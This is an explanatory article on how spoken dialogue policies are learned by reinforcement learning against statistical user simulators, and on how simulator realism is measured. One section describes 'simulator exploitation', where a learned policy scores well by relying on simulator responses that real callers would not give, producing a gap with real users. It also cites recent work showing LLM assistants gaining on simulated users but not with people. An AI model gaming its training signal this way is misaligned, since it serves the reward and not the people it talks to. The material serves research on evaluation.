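# Dialogue policies trained on statistical user simulators, and how they performed with real users

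## How a dialogue policy is learned from a simulated user

A spoken dialogue system is a program that people talk to, usually over the telephone, to do practical things such as book a flight, find a restaurant or ask when the next bus leaves. Most of the systems researchers built from the late 1990s onwards worked by filling slots. A slot is one piece of information the system must obtain, such as a destination city or a travel date. Once the slots are filled, the system searches a database and reads out the results. Because speech recognisers often misheard callers, the system also needed a rule for when to ask, when to check and when to move on. Designers at first wrote that rule by hand. Then several groups tried to have a computer learn it by trial and error. This required far more conversations than real callers would tolerate, so they had the system practise on a program that imitated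 a caller.

A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into words, or into a list of likely word sequences. A language understanding component then turns the words into a dialogue act, a coded form of their meaning. For example, "I want to go to London" becomes something like inform(destination=London). The dialogue manager updates its record of the conversation and then applies the dialogue policy, the rule that picks the system's next act from the state of the conversation. Training sets this rule, which older papers call a strategy. The output side turns the chosen act into a sentence and speaks it.

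Confirmation is the clearest example of what such a rule has to cover. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes two styles. With explicit confirmation, the system asks directly whether a value is right ("Your destination is New York, is that correct?"). With implicit confirmation, it repeats the value while asking for something else ("And on what date do you want to go to New York?"), so that the caller can object. The implicit style saves a turn, but if the city is wrong, the misunderstanding can take a long time to repair. Which style works better depends on how often the recogniser makes errors and how callers respond to them, and designers could only guess at both.

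### States, actions, rewards

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, proposed to treat the design of a dialogue as an optimisation problem and gave it the form of a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward. At each step the dialogue manager is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a number r as reward and lands in a new state s′. The Markov property requires that s′ and r depend only on s and a, and not on how the conversation reached s. A policy π assigns an action to every state. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

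R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

For slot-filling systems, the usual reward was task success minus the number of turns. A typical version gives 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtracts one for each system turn, so a success offsets twenty turns. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trace this choice to work on predicting callers' satisfaction from measurable features of a call, where success and length were usually the best predictors. The specific weights have less support, and Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, call them fairly ad hoc.

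Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find a good policy by trying actions and recording the rewards. One of the simplest, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each exchange the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

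The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a learning rate that shrinks as the program visits the pair more often. Suppose an entry is 5, the reward for the turn is −1, the highest entry in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new value is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.5. Early on, the program takes mostly random actions to explore, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest entry. Once the entries have settled, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry in each state's row.

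### Four slots

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) applied this method to a small flight-booking task. The task has four slots (origin, destination, date and time), and each is unknown, known or confirmed, which makes 3⁴ = 81 states. Including the actual cities, dates and times in the state would make the number unmanageable. In each turn, the system can request each slot, confirm it implicitly, confirm it explicitly or leave it alone, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Removing the empty turn and adding an action for hanging up keeps the total at 256, so the table has 81 × 256 = 20,736 entries.

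The group had recordings of 697 dialogues between 97 users and Communicator, a set of American travel-booking systems. To visit each entry in the table even once, these dialogues would each have to run for about 30 system turns, with no pair ever repeated. An estimate needs many samples of each entry, because callers respond to the same prompt in different ways. The recorded systems also follow the policies their designers gave them, so they visit the same few paths repeatedly. With six slots instead of four, the table would have nearly three million entries.

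The group shrank the problem by ruling out pointless actions, such as confirming a slot that is still unknown or asking again for one already known. By simple counting, those rules leave 1,296 pairs if hanging up is always allowed. The remaining design questions are when to confirm, in which style, and how many slots to deal with at once. The group still ran 100,000 training dialogues for each policy. Running a million changed nothing, so 100,000 was ample for this task.

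The reward favours short dialogues. A system that asks for all four slots at once, confirms them all together and hangs up takes three actions, while one that asks for and explicitly confirms each slot in turn takes nine. With γ at 0.9, as in the experiment, and the 20 points awarded at the hang-up, the shorter dialogue has a return of about 13.5 and the longer one about 2.5. The reward does not account for the fact that people cannot answer four questions at once. The policy can learn this only from the user's responses, which a program generates during training.

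### Fitting a simulator, then training against it

Between 1998 and 2002, most groups learned policies directly from recorded dialogues. They counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, used the proportions as transition probabilities, and computed the best policy from them. Frampton and Lemon point out that in practice this produced only partial policies, in which the system learned its action in a few chosen states and the researchers fixed the rest by hand. A policy computed this way also cannot include an action that the recorded systems never took.

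The alternative has two phases. Researchers first fit a user simulator to the recorded dialogues. A user simulator (a "user model" in older papers) is a program that produces user responses so that a policy can be trained or tested without people. It usually produces dialogue acts rather than words or sound, and a second component, the error model, corrupts those acts to imitate recognition and understanding errors. In the second phase, the dialogue manager interacts with the simulator for as many dialogues as learning requires and updates its table after every exchange. The simulator takes the place of the MDP's transition probabilities because it determines what comes next, given the state and the system's action.

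Training on a simulator has considerable advantages. The supply of dialogues is unlimited, researchers can redefine the states and retrain overnight, and the policy can try things no recorded system did. The method is most useful when the policy tries something new, but the simulator then has to respond to a situation that its data barely cover, if at all.

Researchers needed more simulated dialogues once they stopped assuming that the system knows the state of the conversation. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) instead keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the conversation. After each turn it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the states that best explain the recogniser's latest output, so a city the caller keeps repeating becomes more probable even if the recogniser gets it wrong once.

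The policy must now map beliefs to actions, and beliefs vary continuously. Practical systems reduced them to a handful of features, but training was still slow. Young and colleagues describe a typical design with five features, ten actions, and 750 to 1,000 reference points in the space of beliefs, which takes around 100,000 simulated dialogues to train. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, a 2011 study with paid callers, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues collected 2,960 rated dialogues in 24 days. At that pace, collecting 100,000 would take more than two years, and any change to the features or the reward would mean starting over. The group wrote that with conventional algorithms a simulator "appears essential", though its own trial showed that an algorithm needing fewer dialogues could learn without one.

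### Three kinds of test

A policy trained in this way can face three kinds of test, and they support very different conclusions.

The easiest test is to run the policy on the simulator that trained it. Schatzmann and colleagues observed in 2005 that this amounts to testing on the training data, because the dialogues are new but come from the same simulated user. They also called it the standard technique of the time. Frampton and Lemon make the same criticism of the pioneering work of 2000, in which the policy was tested on its training simulator and never on real users. Such a test shows that the learning algorithm works, but it can show little more.

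Researchers can test a policy on a held-out simulator, which is one they did not use to train it. In a cross-model evaluation, they train a policy on each of several simulators and test every policy on every simulator. A policy that has only adapted to the quirks of one simulator should do badly on another. But two simulators may share a quirk, particularly if researchers fitted both to the same recordings, so the test can miss this problem.

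Tests with people also vary. Paid subjects work through assigned tasks ("find a pub that allows children and has a television") and have no stake in the result, whereas members of the public who ring a bus information line at night need the answer. Most of the human evidence on learned policies comes from paid subjects, because few research groups had a live service to experiment on.

Researchers have since repeated the same three tests with large language models as both the assistant and the simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a text assistant against a language model instructed to play a user. The assistant's score out of 100 rose from 68.5 to 88.5 with that simulator, and from 60.9 to 72.9 with a held-out simulator that the group had fitted to real users' messages. When 283 people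 compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the trained one to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. Language models scored the simulated tests and people judged the last, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the twelve-point gain with the held-out simulator came with no measurable gain among people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, also from 2026, compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people and warned that success with a simulator shows only that the system can handle that simulator.

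### What counts as success

The tests are hard to compare because "success" often meant different things in them. Subjective success is reported by the user, while objective success is computed from what the system delivered. In the 2000 work, a dialogue succeeded if the system presented any data at all. In the 2005 flight task, it succeeded if all four slots were filled and confirmed. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues used two objective criteria. Partial completion required the system to name a venue that fit the task, and full completion also required it to supply every detail the task called for, such as the postcode. For subjective success, their callers pressed 1 if satisfied and 0 if not.

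In 466 calls to a policy trained on a simulator, callers reported success 85.7% of the time, but objective success, measured as full completion, was 63.7%. When a call fell short of full completion, callers still reported success 68% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy that acted at random. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily notice failure when a system behaves absurdly, but tend to approve when it behaves sensibly. Objective success can understate how well a system did, for example when a caller forgets to ask for the postcode. So a 10-point difference between two trials may be poor evidence that one policy is better if one trial used callers' reports and the other used logs.

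### The gap, and exploitation

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance with real people. Young and colleagues report that a policy could easily score very high on the training simulator and then do poorly in field trials. They attribute this to how well policy optimisation exploits inconsistent behaviour in a simulator.

Simulator exploitation here means behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator responds in a way real users would not. It is one of several causes of a gap between simulated and real performance. Suppose a policy confirms every slot explicitly, but real callers phone from noisier places than the error model allowed for. Dialogues get longer and more of them fail because the environment has changed, not because the policy was exploiting a fault in the simulator. A handwritten policy would have suffered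 too. In exploitation, an action acquires a high Q-value because the simulator responds to it more favourably than real users would. Correcting that fault and retraining the policy should make the action disappear.

A hand-written policy is a useful control because it wasn't trained against the simulator. If its performance drops as much as the learned policy's when real users replace the simulator, changed conditions probably explain the drop. If the learned policy's performance drops much more, it may have exploited flaws in the simulator, or real callers may have led it into states that the simulator never produced, where its table still holds more or less arbitrary starting values. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at what the policy does.

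In the four-slot task, every policy that Schatzmann and colleagues trained in 2005 opened the call by asking for all four slots at once, because none of their three simulators allowed for a caller's reluctance to answer so many questions together. Testing the policies on one another's simulators could not have revealed this fault, because all three simulators shared it.

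## How statistical simulators decide what the user says

At every turn, a user simulator uses the system's latest act and whatever it has stored about the conversation to choose an act for the user. Simulators published between 1997 and 2010 differ mainly in what they store, which limits the kinds of caller they can imitate. Pietquin (2006), in *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realistic Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation*, argued that there is no point in simulating words or sound, because a dialogue policy uses only acts.

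### One act back

The oldest statistical design is a lookup table, which Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed in 1997. Ideally, a simulator would use the probability of each user act given everything that both sides have said so far. No collection of recordings could supply those probabilities, because almost every conversation is unique after a few turns. The group therefore kept only the last system act:

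p(uₜ | sₜ, uₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, …, s₀) ≈ p(uₜ | sₜ)

Here uₜ is the user act at turn t and sₜ is the system act just before it. Speech researchers call this a bigram model, meaning that it predicts each item from the one before it. The table has a row for every system act and a column for every user act. To respond, the simulator draws a user act at random, using the probabilities in the row for the system act it has just received.

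The table can be filled in by counting answers in recorded dialogues. If the recordings contain 200 requests for a destination and callers answered London to 60 of them, then p(inform(to=London) | request(to)) is 60/200, or 0.3. The method isn't specific to flights or trains, so it can be used for any task with recordings. However, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that Eckert's group did not fit the table to real dialogues.

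The simulator stores nothing between turns, so its answers can contradict each other. When the system asks for the destination, the simulator draws a plausible one without considering the origin it gave a moment earlier. In an example from the 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, the simulated caller asks to fly from New York to New York. Pietquin gives a similar example from a train-booking application. The simulated caller asks to go from Brussels to Paris, rejects the system's correct summary of that request, gives Paris as the departure city, and then confirms a trip from Paris to Paris.

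A bigram simulator does even worse when the system repeats a question. Pietquin's train task has 50 cities. If all 50 were equally common in the recordings, a simulator asked twice for its departure city would give the same answer only one time in 50, whereas a real caller would nearly always repeat the first answer. Pietquin also observes that the average length of the simulated dialogues changes with the number of possible answers to a question, as one would expect if the system keeps trying to settle a slot whose value changes each time the simulator answers.

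The same three researchers then revised the design, and later papers call the result the Levin model. It rules out responses that make no sense after a given system act, such as "yes" in reply to "Where are you flying from?". The designers list the sensible reactions to each type of system act, estimate probabilities for those, and set all the others to zero. For a request for slot x, the simulator needs two things:

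p(provide x | request x) and p(n | request x)

where n is the number of other slots that the caller fills in without being asked. Raising the probability of providing x makes the simulated caller more cooperative, and shifting weight towards larger values of n makes it take more initiative. The group estimated a few of these numbers from ATIS, a collection of spoken queries about air travel, and set the rest by common sense.

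The Levin model has far fewer parameters to estimate, but its responses still depend only on the last system turn, so its simulated callers can keep changing their destination or repeating themselves for a long time. Its list of sensible reactions is also designed for a certain style of dialogue. When Schatzmann, Georgila and Young fitted the model to the Communicator recordings, they found that these systems never asked callers to relax a preference ("Would you also consider another airline?"), which the Levin model provides for. The systems spent much of their time on confirmations, so the group added parameters such as p(yes | explicit confirmation of x). This probability is the same whether or not the system has the right value, so the simulated caller accepts a wrong city as often as a correct one.

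A bigger obstacle was that the recordings contained too few examples of most cities. The original bigram and Levin models treat inform(from=London) and inform(from=Boston) as different acts, so they need a separate probability for each city. The group kept the probabilities for the kind of act and the slot, but took the value from a goal that the program drew at random at the start of each dialogue. Its versions therefore give the same city every time the system asks, which the original designs would not do. This 2005 comparison probably makes the bigram and Levin models look better than a test of the published designs would have.

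Real turns also often contain several acts. A Communicator system might confirm the origin and ask for the destination in one turn, and the caller might correct the origin and ignore the question. Estimating probabilities for whole turns would have needed far more data, so the group had the simulator generate one user act for each system act. Real callers often don't respond to an implicit confirmation or an apology, so this bigram simulator produces too many user acts.

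### A goal for the whole call

Scheffler and Young (2001), in *Corpus-Based Dialogue Simulation for Automatic Strategy Learning and Evaluation*, gave the simulated caller an explicit state that lasts from turn to turn. The state includes a goal, which is a table of slots and values that stays fixed for the whole call, and a status for each slot. The simulator reaches a response by moving through a network of choice points that maps every route a caller could take through the dialogue.

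The simulator makes some choices at random and others according to the simulated user's goal. In the survey's cinema example, the simulator first chooses at random whether the caller mumbles incomprehensibly or makes a request. If the caller makes a request, the goal determines whether it is for a list of films or for showtimes. Scheffler and Young estimated the probabilities of the random choices from dialogues recorded by a prototype system.

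The simulated caller stays consistent because every step that depends on the goal refers to the same table. However, someone has to map out all the routes through the dialogue for each new task and decide which choices are random. A working prototype can automate part of this if its designers have already defined which user acts are acceptable in each state. The simulation cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the map.

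Pietquin's design does without the map. It takes the probabilities of the Levin model and makes them depend on the goal and on a simple memory, so that the number to estimate becomes p(provide x | request x, goal, memory). The goal lists a value for each slot and a priority, high or low, which governs how readily the simulated caller will give that value up. The memory, which Pietquin calls knowledge, is a counter for each slot that records how often the slot has come up. Leaving aside background noise and the system's internal state, each turn breaks down into three factors:

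p(u, g, k | s, k⁻) = p(k | s, k⁻) × p(g | k) × p(u | s, g, k)

The simulator first updates the knowledge k from its previous value k⁻ and the system's utterance s. It may then modify the goal g based on that knowledge, and finally draws the user act u.

In Pietquin's demonstration, the simulated caller wanted to travel from Brussels to Paris in business class, leaving at 8.30 and arriving at 1 pm, with high priority on the arrival time. Pietquin ran this caller against a system that chose its acts at random. When the system suggested a later arrival, the caller refused because of the priority, and when the counter for the arrival city reached three, it hung up. The caller also said yes when asked to confirm that it wanted to go to Brussels, although its goal was Paris. The coded act behind that question names no city, so the mistake probably came in when Pietquin wrote the acts out as sentences.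 However, the simulator also can't check an act against its goal if the act has no value.

Pietquin's probabilities are hard to learn from data. With 50 cities, 48 times of day and two classes, the train task has about 11.5 million possible goals, too many to estimate a separate set of probabilities for each from any set of recordings. The 2006 survey reports that Pietquin chose them all by hand. In the 2005 comparison, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young found a way to train the model by reducing the goal to a few properties, such as whether a slot is part of the goal and whether the caller has already provided it. With these two yes-or-no properties, there are only four cases per slot to estimate.

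They also needed to know what the recorded callers had wanted, which nobody had noted down. So they used a program to add every value a caller gave in the transcripts to that caller's goal. If a caller gave two different cities for the same slot, the later one replaced the earlier one. The resulting goal is a guess, and the group admits that the true goal can never be known. A caller who asks for a morning flight, learns that there isn't one and settles for the afternoon is recorded as wanting an afternoon flight.

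In the version the group trained, the goal stays the same throughout the call, so simulated callers never change their minds. They also tend not to mention anything outside their goal. Many real callers asked for things the slots could not represent, such as a window seat or rental car insurance.

All of these models also share a weakness that giving the simulated user a goal does not fix. They estimate one set of probabilities from all callers together and draw from it afresh at every turn. Suppose half of real callers always volunteer extra information and the other half never do. The pooled estimate of 0.5 matches the average, but over four questions only one simulated caller in eight would behave the same way every time, whereas every real caller would. The 2006 survey makes the more general criticism that a user's expertise and cooperativeness should stay fixed within a dialogue and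 vary between dialogues.

### Longer histories

A caller's earlier behaviour helps predict what they will do next, so a longer record of the conversation can improve a simulator's predictions. An n-gram simulator chooses the next user act at random, weighting each act by how often it followed the previous n − 1 acts in the training data. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2005), in *Learning User Simulations for Information State Update Dialogue Systems*, built simulators of this type from the Communicator recordings, with n from 2 to 5.

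Even a small increase in n helps, because the systems often performed several acts in a row before the caller spoke. A system might confirm two cities and then ask for a date, and a bigram simulator would choose its reply based only on the request for the date. A bigram's window was long enough to cover 37% of the runs of consecutive system acts in the recordings, a trigram's 66%, a 4-gram's 88% and a 5-gram's 94%.

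Longer histories, however, appear less often in the training data. A second study, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Georgila, Henderson and Lemon, 2006), used a larger set of 1,683 dialogues with more detailed labels. These contained 74 different system acts and 522 different user turns, counting each combination of acts as a separate type. A 4-gram looks at the three preceding items, and 596 possible items make about 212 million possible histories. Most of these would never occur in a real call, but the recordings had only 125,388 annotated points for learning the ones that do. When a history does not appear in the training data, the simulator drops the oldest item and looks up the shorter history instead, which is called backing off. A 5-gram simulator may therefore behave like a bigram in a situation that is new to it.

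The 2006 study also tried a less demanding form of memory. Its "advanced" n-grams attach a flag to each item in the history, which is 1 if the slots concerned are both filled and confirmed, and 0 otherwise. A caller is unlikely to give the destination again once the system has confirmed it, and the flag lets the simulator learn this even if the confirmation came long before. But each flag can double the number of histories, so a 4-gram, with three flags, may have eight times as many. In tests, the flags improved predictions for bigrams and trigrams, but not for 4-grams and 5-grams, where data was already scarce.

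Georgila and colleagues also built a simulator that does not need to have seen a history before. It describes the state of the conversation by a list of features, most of them yes-or-no facts, such as whether the departure date is filled or whether the system has just asked for a city. There were 290 features in 2005 and 1,282 in 2006. Each user act has a weight for every feature. The simulator multiplies features by weights and adds up the products to give each act a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

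p(a | s) = exp(wₐ · f(s)) / Σ exp(w_b · f(s))

In this formula, f(s) is the list of features in state s, wₐ is the list of weights for act a, and the sum runs over all user acts b. If there were only three acts, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights step by step to make the acts that real callers chose more probable, and penalises large weights so that a few odd examples do not dominate the result.

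The model makes similar predictions for two states that share most of their features, even if one of them never occurred in the recordings. This matters for reinforcement learning, which drives the conversation into unfamiliar states. However, each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. If callers get annoyed by a repeated question only when the system has also misheard them, the model cannot represent this unless someone adds a feature for the combination. According to the 2005 study, the model is equivalent to a single-layer neural network; later neural simulators could learn such combinations.

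None of these simulators has an explicit goal. Their acts name a slot without giving its value, so the output is "provides the destination" rather than "London". A simulated caller therefore can't contradict itself about a city or detect that the system has the wrong one. When Georgila and colleagues ran their simulators against a dialogue policy, they gave the policy 25 points for each filled slot and another 25 if the slot was confirmed. They assumed that confirmed slots are more likely to be correct, but the simulated dialogues did not test this.

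The simulators in the 2005 comparison and the 2006 study learned from the speech recognisers' output in the Communicator data rather than what callers actually said, so recognition errors are mixed into the estimated user behaviour. If the recogniser often turned "Boston" into gibberish, the simulated caller often produces gibberish when asked for a city. Researchers therefore don't need a separate error model, but they can't simulate a noisier line or a better recogniser without changing the simulated caller too.

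### The agenda

Schatzmann and others at Cambridge introduced the agenda-based simulator in 2007. Like the designs of Scheffler and Young and of Pietquin, it gives the simulated caller a goal. It also gives the caller a plan, which is a stack of acts the caller still intends to perform. A stack is a list where a program adds and removes items only at the top.

*Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (Keizer, Gašić and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulator for a system that gives tourist information. Each simulated caller's goal consists of a type of venue, constraints and requests. For example, a caller might want a restaurant with the constraints food=Italian and area=east, and request its address and phone number. The simulator generates these goals at random from a domain description that lists the allowed combinations.

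The agenda turns the constraints in this goal into acts that inform the system, and the requests into acts that ask it for something. When a system act arrives, the simulator compares it with the goal, updates the status of each part, and pushes new acts onto the agenda as needed. If the system asks about the area, for example, the simulator puts inform(area=east) at the top, and if the system gets a value wrong, it adds a correction. The simulator then pops one or more acts off the top as its response. The other acts stay on the agenda until they reach the top, so the simulator still asks for the phone number after the system interrupts to confirm something.

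A short exchange about train tickets shows how an agenda-based simulator differs from a bigram simulator. The agenda-based caller's goal is to travel from York to London and learn the price. The bigram simulator has no goal. It has only a table in which York and London are common answers to questions about the origin or destination, "yes" usually follows a confirmation question, and callers sometimes name a new destination after hearing about a train. Both simulators receive the same four system acts, and by the third, the recogniser has misrecognised York as Leeds.

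| System act | Bigram response | Agenda after pushing (top first) | Agenda-based response |
|---|---|---|---|
| request(from) | inform(from=York) | inform(from=York); inform(to=London); request(price); bye | inform(from=York) |
| request(to) | inform(to=York) | inform(to=London); request(price); bye | inform(to=London) |
| confirm(from=Leeds) | yes | no; inform(from=York); request(price); bye | no, inform(from=York) |
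| offer(train=10:15) | inform(to=Leeds) | request(price); bye | request(price) |

The bigram caller starts in York and asks to go to York. It then agrees that it is starting from Leeds, and asks to go to Leeds. Each response commonly follows the act just before it, so checking one pair of acts at a time would find little wrong. The agenda-based caller rejects Leeds because its goal contains York. The simulator pushes "no" and the correct city onto the stack, pops both in the same turn, and returns to the price once the system has offered a train.

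The agenda-based simulator behaves this consistently because of its rules for updating the goal and the stack, which designers can write without any recorded calls. Data is needed for the choices the rules leave open, such as how many acts to pop at once, though the original 2007 simulator used hand-set values for these too.

### Learning from a plan that nobody recorded

Estimating these choices from recordings is harder than filling in a bigram table, because the recordings contain what callers said but not what they planned to say. A caller who gives only a destination may have planned to give the date next, or may have had no particular date in mind. The two cases require different probabilities, but the transcript is the same in both.

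In a second paper from 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young treated both the goal and the agenda as hidden and estimated the probabilities with a variant of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved parts. EM starts with rough probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each possible sequence of hidden states is, given the acts in the recording. It then re-estimates the probabilities from all those sequences, weighting each by its likelihood, and repeats the two steps until the probabilities barely change. For the caller who gives only a destination, both explanations would be counted, with more weight on the more plausible one.

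Keizer and colleagues wrote that this method does not readily scale to more complex interactions, such as calls in which the caller's goal changes midway. Their own version does not have to consider every possible agenda. They kept most of the hand-written rules and marked 23 "random decision points", where a real caller might reasonably do more than one thing. These points are controlled by 27 parameters.

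Most of the decision points are a choice from a short list. When the system offers a venue that matches the goal, for instance, the simulated caller can accept it and ask for more details, or change the goal and look for something else. So the goal is no longer fixed, as it was in the trained version of Pietquin's model. The probability of each option is its share of the decisions counted at that point:

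θᵢⱼ = c(i, j) / Σⱼ c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the number of times that option j at decision point i helped reproduce what a real caller did. If accepting the venue helped 30 times and changing the goal helped 10 times, the simulator changes its goal with probability 0.25.

Other decision points are loops. When the simulated caller is about to give one constraint, it may keep adding others until it draws the option to stop or runs out of constraints. The probability of stopping at each draw is estimated as one divided by the average number of draws needed to match the recorded acts. If four matched turns took one, one, two and four draws, the average is two and the probability is 0.5. A higher probability produces a cautious caller who gives information piece by piece.

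Keizer and colleagues got the counts by replaying the recorded dialogues. The program starts with all options equally likely. It gives the simulator a system act from a recording and has it respond many times, making different random decisions each time. Whenever a response matches the real caller's, the program records the decisions that led to it. This resembles the first round of EM, and the group describes no further rounds.

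Before each replay, the program must also set the caller's goal. It infers this from the whole recorded dialogue by working out what conditions would make each act reasonable. For example, if a caller says inform(area=central), the program adds the constraint that the place must be central. The recordings came from people using a POMDP dialogue system, and three annotators labelled the transcribed speech with dialogue acts. Because these labels describe what callers actually said, the group could fit the simulated caller separately from the recognition errors. A hand-written error model then added those errors.

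Sometimes no combination of decisions reproduces what the caller did. The group tried two ways to handle this. Turn-based matching corrects the simulator's goal and agenda and continues with the next turn, while sequence-based matching abandons the rest of the dialogue. On the training set of 541 dialogues and 4,479 user turns, turn-based matching reproduced 59% of the turns and sequence-based matching 33%. That leaves roughly 2,600 and 1,500 turns respectively, a reasonable number for estimating 27 parameters. But sequence-based matching ignores everything a caller did after the first turn it could not reproduce, so its estimates are biased towards the openings of dialogues and towards callers who behaved as the designers had expected.

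The 59% also means that, even with the correct goal and context, the simulator's rules could not produce about two in five of the responses that real callers gave. More recordings would not change this, because they only adjust the probabilities of options already written into the program. Keizer and colleagues proposed adding more decision points, which means working out by hand what else callers do.

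## Measuring how closely a simulator resembles real users

Keizer and colleagues' simulator could reproduce 59% of the turns in its training recordings. Such coverage is one of many measures of how lifelike a simulator is. Researchers can compare single turns by checking whether the simulator responds as a recorded caller did in the same situation. They can also let it hold whole conversations and compare these, as a set, with real ones. Sometimes a simulator appears realistic by one of these methods and unrealistic by the other.

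### Matching recorded turns

For a turn-by-turn comparison, researchers set aside some recorded dialogues before fitting the simulator. They give it everything up to a certain point in one of these dialogues, let it respond, and count how many of its acts match the caller's:

precision = 100 × matching acts / all acts in the simulated response

recall = 100 × matching acts / all acts in the real response

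If the caller said "no" and gave the right city, but the simulator only said "no", precision is 100% and recall is 50%. A simulator that produces a long list of acts at every turn can have high recall but very low precision, so many papers combine the two in an F-score, 2PR/(P + R).

Schatzmann and colleagues introduced these measures to the field in their 2005 comparison of the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators. On the held-out tenth of the Communicator recordings, the bigram simulator had a precision of 17.8% and a recall of 21.7%. The Levin simulator reached 38.0% and 31.6%, and the Pietquin simulator 40.2% and 33.4%. The bigram simulator's precision was low partly because it produced too many user acts.

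The test is lenient because the program restores the real history after each response, so the simulator's earlier answers don't affect later turns. The group also scored only the type of act and the slot, not the value, so a simulated caller could ask to fly from New York to New York without losing points.

The test is too strict in another respect, because real people in the same position do different things. In 2006, Georgila and colleagues gave the example of a question that 90% of callers answer with their departure city and 10% with a request for help. A simulator that always gives the city matches the recorded caller 90% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as callers do matches only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

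The group proposed averaging precision and recall over all the responses a simulator might draw at random, instead of scoring only the most probable one. It also proposed expected accuracy, the probability that the whole simulated turn is identical to the real one. Published figures depend on how the responses were chosen. The feature-based simulator had a precision of 55.2% when the group always took its most probable response, but a much lower precision when the simulator drew responses at random, as it would in training. Predictable simulators still get higher expected scores, as the 90% and 82% show.

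### Likelihood and divergence

Log-likelihood depends on the probability that the simulator gave to what the caller actually did, so it takes account of the less common responses too. If uₜ is the caller's act at turn t, hₜ is the history before it and q is the simulator's probability, then over m turns

L = Σ log₂ q(uₜ | hₜ) and perplexity = 2^(−L/m)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely acts the simulator is choosing from. If it gives every recorded act a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If it gives even one recorded act a probability of zero, the log-likelihood is minus infinity and the perplexity is infinite, so researchers usually reserve a little probability for acts that never occurred in the training data.

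Georgila and colleagues first applied perplexity to user simulators in 2005. With 48 possible user acts, the feature-based simulator had a perplexity of 2.08, the best 4-gram 3.58 and the best bigram 4.93. The group then ran each simulator for 1,000 dialogues against the same policy, awarding points for filled and confirmed slots and subtracting one for each system action. The feature-based simulator and the 5-gram scored almost the same, with 109.8 and 108.9 points. The feature-based simulator filled more slots, but the system took about nine more actions per dialogue with it.

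Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how often each act occurs in two collections. If act i makes up a share pᵢ of the real acts and qᵢ of the simulated ones,

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is zero when the shares are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q changes it, so researchers often average the two values. They may also add one to every count, because an act missing from one collection would otherwise make the result infinite.

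Responses from real callers show how far these measures can disagree. *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations* (Williams, 2007) studied a telephone service that connects callers to a person they name. When the system asked for a name, 69.2% of responses were a first and last name, 3.3% were a name with a city and state, 14.7% were outside the recogniser's grammar, and 3.9% were silence. In the other 8.9% of cases, the caller hung up. Suppose the system asks each of two simulators this question 1,000 times. One always gives a first and last name, and the other draws its responses in the callers' exact proportions.

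| Measure | Always the commonest act | Callers' own proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected precision | 69.2% | 51.1% |
| Perplexity | infinite | 2.7 |
| KL divergence (averaged, one added to each count) | 1.08 | 0 |

The first simulator has better precision, but its simulated callers never hang up, fall silent or say anything unexpected. A policy trained on it would not learn to handle these behaviours, which make up more than a quarter of what real callers do.

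Divergence can also be low for a simulator that behaves unlike real users. Suppose a system asks for the departure city and the date equally often, and callers always answer the question asked. A simulator that gives either the city or the date at random, with equal probability, will produce both acts in the right proportions. Its divergence will be zero, even though half its answers don't match the question.

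### Telling simulated dialogues from real ones

Schatzmann and colleagues doubted that any single number would be enough. If recorded dialogues last ten turns on average, a designer can make the simulated caller hang up after ten and match that average perfectly. So they compared many properties, including the length of dialogues and turns, the balance between user and system acts, the frequency of each kind of act, and how often and how quickly callers got a booking. They generated 150 dialogues with each simulator. Because the recordings came from four systems, they used the range across those systems as the target.

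The bigram simulator resembled real callers poorly. Its callers talked too much and cooperated so little that the dialogues ended before any booking was complete. The Levin and Pietquin simulators came close to real callers on several averages. Pietquin's was within two turns of the average dialogue length, and the lengths of individual turns had almost the right spread. But dialogue length varied too little with all three simulators, and too few user acts were unintelligible to the system, which suggests that the simulators did not reproduce misunderstandings well. The Levin and Pietquin callers also completed their bookings more often than real callers, though they took longer.

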